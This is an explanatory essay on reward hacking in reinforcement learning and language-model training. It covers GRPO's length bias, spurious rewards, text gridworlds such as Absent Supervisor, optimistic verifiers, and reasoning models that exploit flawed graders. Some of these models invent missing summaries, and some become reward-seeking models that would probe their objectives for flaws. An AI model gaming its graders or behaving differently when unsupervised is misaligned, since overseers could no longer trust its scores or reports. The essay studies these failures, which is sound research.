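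The easiest solution to find can also be a good one. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The researchers wanted to see whether evolution would find a classic design that steers gently towards the brighter side, but many robots approached the light by spinning. The settings that produce spinning make up an extremely large part of the search space, while the classic design needs a delicate balance. Spinning also worked at higher speeds, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often.

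*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varies how easy it is to cheat while keeping the task the same. Language models play the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also holds a file with the answer. The file is hidden at one of six levels of difficulty, from obvious to encrypted and buried among many folders. Five models made 30 attempts at each level, and they cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Two read it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. This is good evidence that ease matters separately from reward, though at the hardest levels some models may have looked for the file without finding it.

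### Stronger search as a cure and a cause

Better exploration should help the submarine, and it would make the Q\*bert bug easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* describes a recent example of each effect.

In the first case, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory too soon, the item appears without having been made. The reward function counted these unusable ghost items. The agent collected the reward for a ghost crafting table but, without a real one, could not make even a wooden pickaxe. Actually crafting items leads to better tools and a much higher total reward, so the failure is optimizer-driven.

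The agent did not learn this hack when its training started from a version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games. The researchers think this version had a stronger habit of crafting things properly, because players do so constantly at that stage. If they are right, better starting habits prevented the hack without any change to the reward.

The second example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier algorithms often failed. A new one, which also rewarded what a language model judged to be progress, succeeded in 40 per cent of games, but without leaving the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance. A nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted it as the real one. The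 earlier algorithms had trained on the same faulty reward without finding this trick, and the researchers suspect that those algorithms had not explored enough of the game.

A stronger optimizer thus removes some failures, like the ghost items, and uncovers others, like the false Oracle. In experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, stronger optimizers mostly uncover failures. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agents' network size, their training length, and the precision of their actions and observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. *SimHack* (2026) reports that when language models are trained to program, generating more answers per problem can make hacking start earlier. More answers raise the chance that one contains a rare hack, which training then reinforces.

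*AI Finds A Way* objects that hacking is not specific to any algorithm, since very different ones find similar exploits. In 1994, for example, simulated creatures meant to evolve fast movement grew into tall towers that fell over, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes. Such repeats show that the objective is partly at fault, but we would also expect them if some behaviours are easy for almost any search to reach. Falling over is one of these behaviours, while the false Oracle appeared only when the search became strong enough to find it.

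## Training rules that shape language models in ways the reward never asked for

The evolution strategies that trained the Atari networks rank whole policies by their scores. Language models usually learn by a rule that turns the reward for an answer into a small change in the probability of each token in it. Details of that rule can change a model's behaviour in ways the reward does not encourage, such as making its wrong answers longer.

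### How a reward becomes an update

In policy-gradient training, the model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes the answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. For an answer $o$ to question $q$ with reward $R$, the average update points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big],$$

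where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, gets its baseline by having the model answer each question $G$ times. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

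$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training then maximizes the average over questions of

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big].$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ in that answer divided by its old probability. Clipping stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in the intended direction.

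### Why wrong answers get longer

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traces the problem with this formula to its two divisions. Dividing by $|o_i|$ turns an advantage of −1 into −0.01 per token for a 100-token answer, but only −0.001 per token for a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

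R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, and found the bias in all of them, although PPO's published formula does not divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text fills the same length, so dividing by it does no harm.

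Their corrected rule, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\tilde A_i\big],\qquad \tilde A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version of the rule, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both rules while the reward was rising, so GRPO's length bias cannot explain all of the growth. After the reward had nearly levelled off, answers kept getting longer only under GRPO. The corrected rule also led to much shorter wrong answers on five test sets, with no loss of accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the length-bias explanation with a simpler training method, which produced longer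 outputs when the model learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

A long wrong answer and a short one both earn a reward of 0, so they tie under the test and the case counts as objective-driven. The training rule always favors the long one. A small length penalty would favor the short one instead, but so does correcting the rule, which leaves the reward unchanged.

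The length bias could also cause a real error in estimation. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often. The careful one works at length on problems it can solve and gives up quickly on the others. The hasty one answers quickly when it recognizes a problem and rambles when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.35. The last two columns show each strategy's average signal, without the division by the standard deviation.

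| Strategy | Correct | Length if right | Length if wrong | Signal divided by length | Signal without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 1,000 | 100 | −0.0018 | +0.05 |
| Hasty | 30% | 100 | 1,000 | +0.0017 | −0.05 |

The careful strategy earns more reward, but dividing by length makes training reinforce the hasty one. These numbers are invented. In the experiment, the two rules reached similar accuracy, which suggests that such reversals had little effect there.

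Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups and no clipping or length bias, dividing by it amounts to maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. Raising the success rate on one question from 0 to 10 per cent then adds 0.64 to the objective, while raising it on another from 50 to 65 per cent adds only 0.30, although the second change improves average accuracy more.

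*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this division as giving very easy and very hard questions larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true only of the rare answers to those questions. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, for an average size of 0.66. In an even split, every answer gets 1 or −1, so the average size is 1. The division narrows the gap in average size between hard and evenly split questions but doesn't reverse it.

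### Learning from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 21.4 percentage points. Random rewards carry no information about the answers, so the updates should cancel out. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

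They attribute the result to clipping. With $\epsilon=0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.02 once it reaches 0.024, and stops lowering it at 0.016. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can't reach, but the lower limit is 0.68. Clipping therefore limits random decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not random increases, so likely tokens become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same asymmetry.

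On this account, training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often works through a problem by writing code that it never runs. The share of its answers with such code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent under spurious rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from these rewards.

A rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen on newly generated calculations. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed small, unstable gains at best with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed with inverted ones.

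These explanations are compatible. Clipping may determine which habits grow stronger, while leaked problems explain why the stronger habits score so well on one test. But some researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to have this effect. They also report gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to those models' strength. *Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

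A random reward gives every behaviour the same expected score, so any consistent change in behaviour must come from the training rule and the model's initial tendencies. In Qwen's case the change looked like progress, but the same mechanism could equally strengthen a bad tendency.

### Gridworlds for language models

A model's starting habits also matter when the reward is informative. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Each specification environment has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers want. The prompts give the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

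In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a hazardous square. The hidden reward always deducts points for crossing it, but the observed reward does so only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to travel around a small track, and it earns points for entering tiles marked with arrows. The table gives averages over 100 episodes of at most 50 moves each.

| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
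|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao treat the gap in Absent Supervisor as specification gaming, but under the test the failure is optimizer-driven. The models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there. An agent that always went the long way round would score about 40 on both measures, well above the models' 28.1 and 25.8 on the observed measure. A better optimizer would first learn to avoid the hazard when supervised. It might then learn to cross the hazard only when unsupervised, which would save a few moves and would be an objective-driven failure.

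In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. In the standard version of the environment, entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 points and every move loses 1. A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrow tiles, for a net gain of 4 points, while stepping on and off one tile gains 1 point every two moves. Both earn half a point per move, so the loop scores as well as a lap, which is a flaw in the objective. GPT-5-mini's low average must come from other moves, since the loop in that episode began only after move 36.

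A vague task explains only part of the failure. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version earned without that instruction. Good scores can also be misleading. The Thinking version scored 41.3 in an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off, because it mistook the tile that interrupts it for an item to collect and walked onto it.

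They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. That reward rose, while the hidden one failed to improve and sometimes fell. They argue that a model that starts out competent quickly finds a strategy that earns reward and settles on it before trying a safer one. The pattern persisted when they tried to fix it with larger models, finer credit for individual moves, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer record of past moves, and entropy regularization, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied.

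This resembles the submarine that never surfaces, except that here the model stops exploring early because it is skilled rather than clumsy. Whether finding the safer strategy would help depends on the environment. In Absent Supervisor, that strategy earns more observed reward than always taking the shortcut, so training would tend to keep it. In Boat Race, it earns only as much as the loop, so the reward would not push a model that found both to give up the loop.

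### Checkers that score too high or too low

Gao and colleagues had to treat a large reward model's scores as the truth when they measured overoptimization. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model with 4 billion parameters has to state the decision and cite the features responsible. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

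The true score is $2PR/(P+R)$, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that matter, and recall $R$ is the share of a sufficient reason that the model cites. The researchers trained the model against this score and against several faulty verifiers. One of these verifiers checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features matter, the scores compare as follows.

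| Cited features | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right three | 1 | 1 | 1 | full marks |
| two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | less than full marks |
| the right three and five others | 0.38 | 1 | 0.55 | full marks |

The sufficiency check is optimistic: on average, it scores explanations above their true value. Models can safely satisfy it by citing nearly every feature, and the trained models did this, citing about eight on average. The word count of their explanations did not reveal this. Another optimistic verifier, which measured only recall, had a similar effect.

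| Trained against | Verifier's final score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Before training, the true score was 0.731. The verifier that checks only the decision failed differently. Nearly every answer contained the right decision, so all the answers in a group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. This failure depends on the training rule as much as on the verifier, because the rule calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of its group, so equal rewards make every advantage zero.

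Pessimistic verifiers, which score explanations too low on average, mostly weakened the learning signal. Random errors in reading the cited features, for example, did this without giving the model a trick to learn. Relative to how often they ranked a worse explanation above a better one, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The ratio was 3.2 in the replications, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish the size of the difference. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The amount varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why.

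This asymmetry makes sense for any optimizer that selects for high scores, because training makes overrated behaviour more common, while underrated behaviour becomes rarer and has less influence. The padding is an estimation error if the stated objective is a faithful explanation. If the objective is the verifier's score, the padding scores as well as the correct answer, so the fault is in the objective.

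### Reasoning models after training

Similar habits appear in finished models on tasks they did not train on. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight tasks that a model can exploit for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format, so a model that invents the missing summary gets full marks.

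In a comparison of four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the trained model exploited the tasks more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. The smallest overall increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other trained models.

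Training may have made the models more likely to use an exploit they could reach, or only better at reaching it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some untrained models made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach the exploit. In the pair with the smallest increase, training also included another method, which learns from preferences between answers.

Reasoning for longer lets a model search more, which can uncover an exploit but also gives the model a chance to reconsider it. All six models exploited the tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less with more reasoning on at least one task. Two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning.

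These tasks are designed so that exploits score highly, which means the objective is at fault whenever a model uses one. The differences between models show how much a model's training history affects whether it exploits this flaw. Giving the models a way to abandon the task, or telling them not to use a particular exploit, substantially reduced the cheating but did not end it.

### What varied training favours

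A trait can spread during training without earning any reward if it tends to accompany something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. If no action showed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

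The model's initial behaviour therefore matters as well as the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning changes a behaviour from how common the behaviour is beforehand and how much reward it gains. After the developers fitted a single constant to one run, the related equation for reward predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

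*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score highly and acts accordingly.

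A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed through a separate trick for each environment or through one general strategy, and both earn the same reward. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer. Each unit of training multiplies the weight of whatever it reinforces by $e$, about 2.72, and 10 units are divided equally among $N$ environments. Each trick grows by a factor of $e^{10/N}$, while the general strategy grows by $e^{10}$ because training in every environment reinforces it.

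| Environments | General strategy's final weight relative to each trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.1 |

With five or more environments, the general strategy overtakes the tricks despite starting far behind. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. A reader commenting on that post pointed out the main assumption, that learning a strategy in one environment strengthens it in the others.

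Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat that circles for points hacks its reward without having any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might refrain from cheating on a programming test because it expects a grader to catch it. The test would show no failure, since the model does what its designers want. But this good behaviour depends on the grader, and the same model would have a reason to look for flaws in every objective it is given.

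Evidence that training produces such models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the variety of their training explains the different results.
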